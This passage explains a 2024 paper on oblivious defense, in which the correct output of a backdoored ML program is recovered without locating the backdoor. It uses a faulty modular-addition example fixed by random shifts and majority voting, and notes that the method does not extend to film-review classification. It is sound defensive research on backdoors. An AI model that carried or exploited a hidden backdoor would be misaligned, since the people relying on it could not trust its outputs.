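A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right more than half the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or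 certain simple logical rules. Film reviews have no known structure of this kind that would let a defender work out one review's label from the labels of others.
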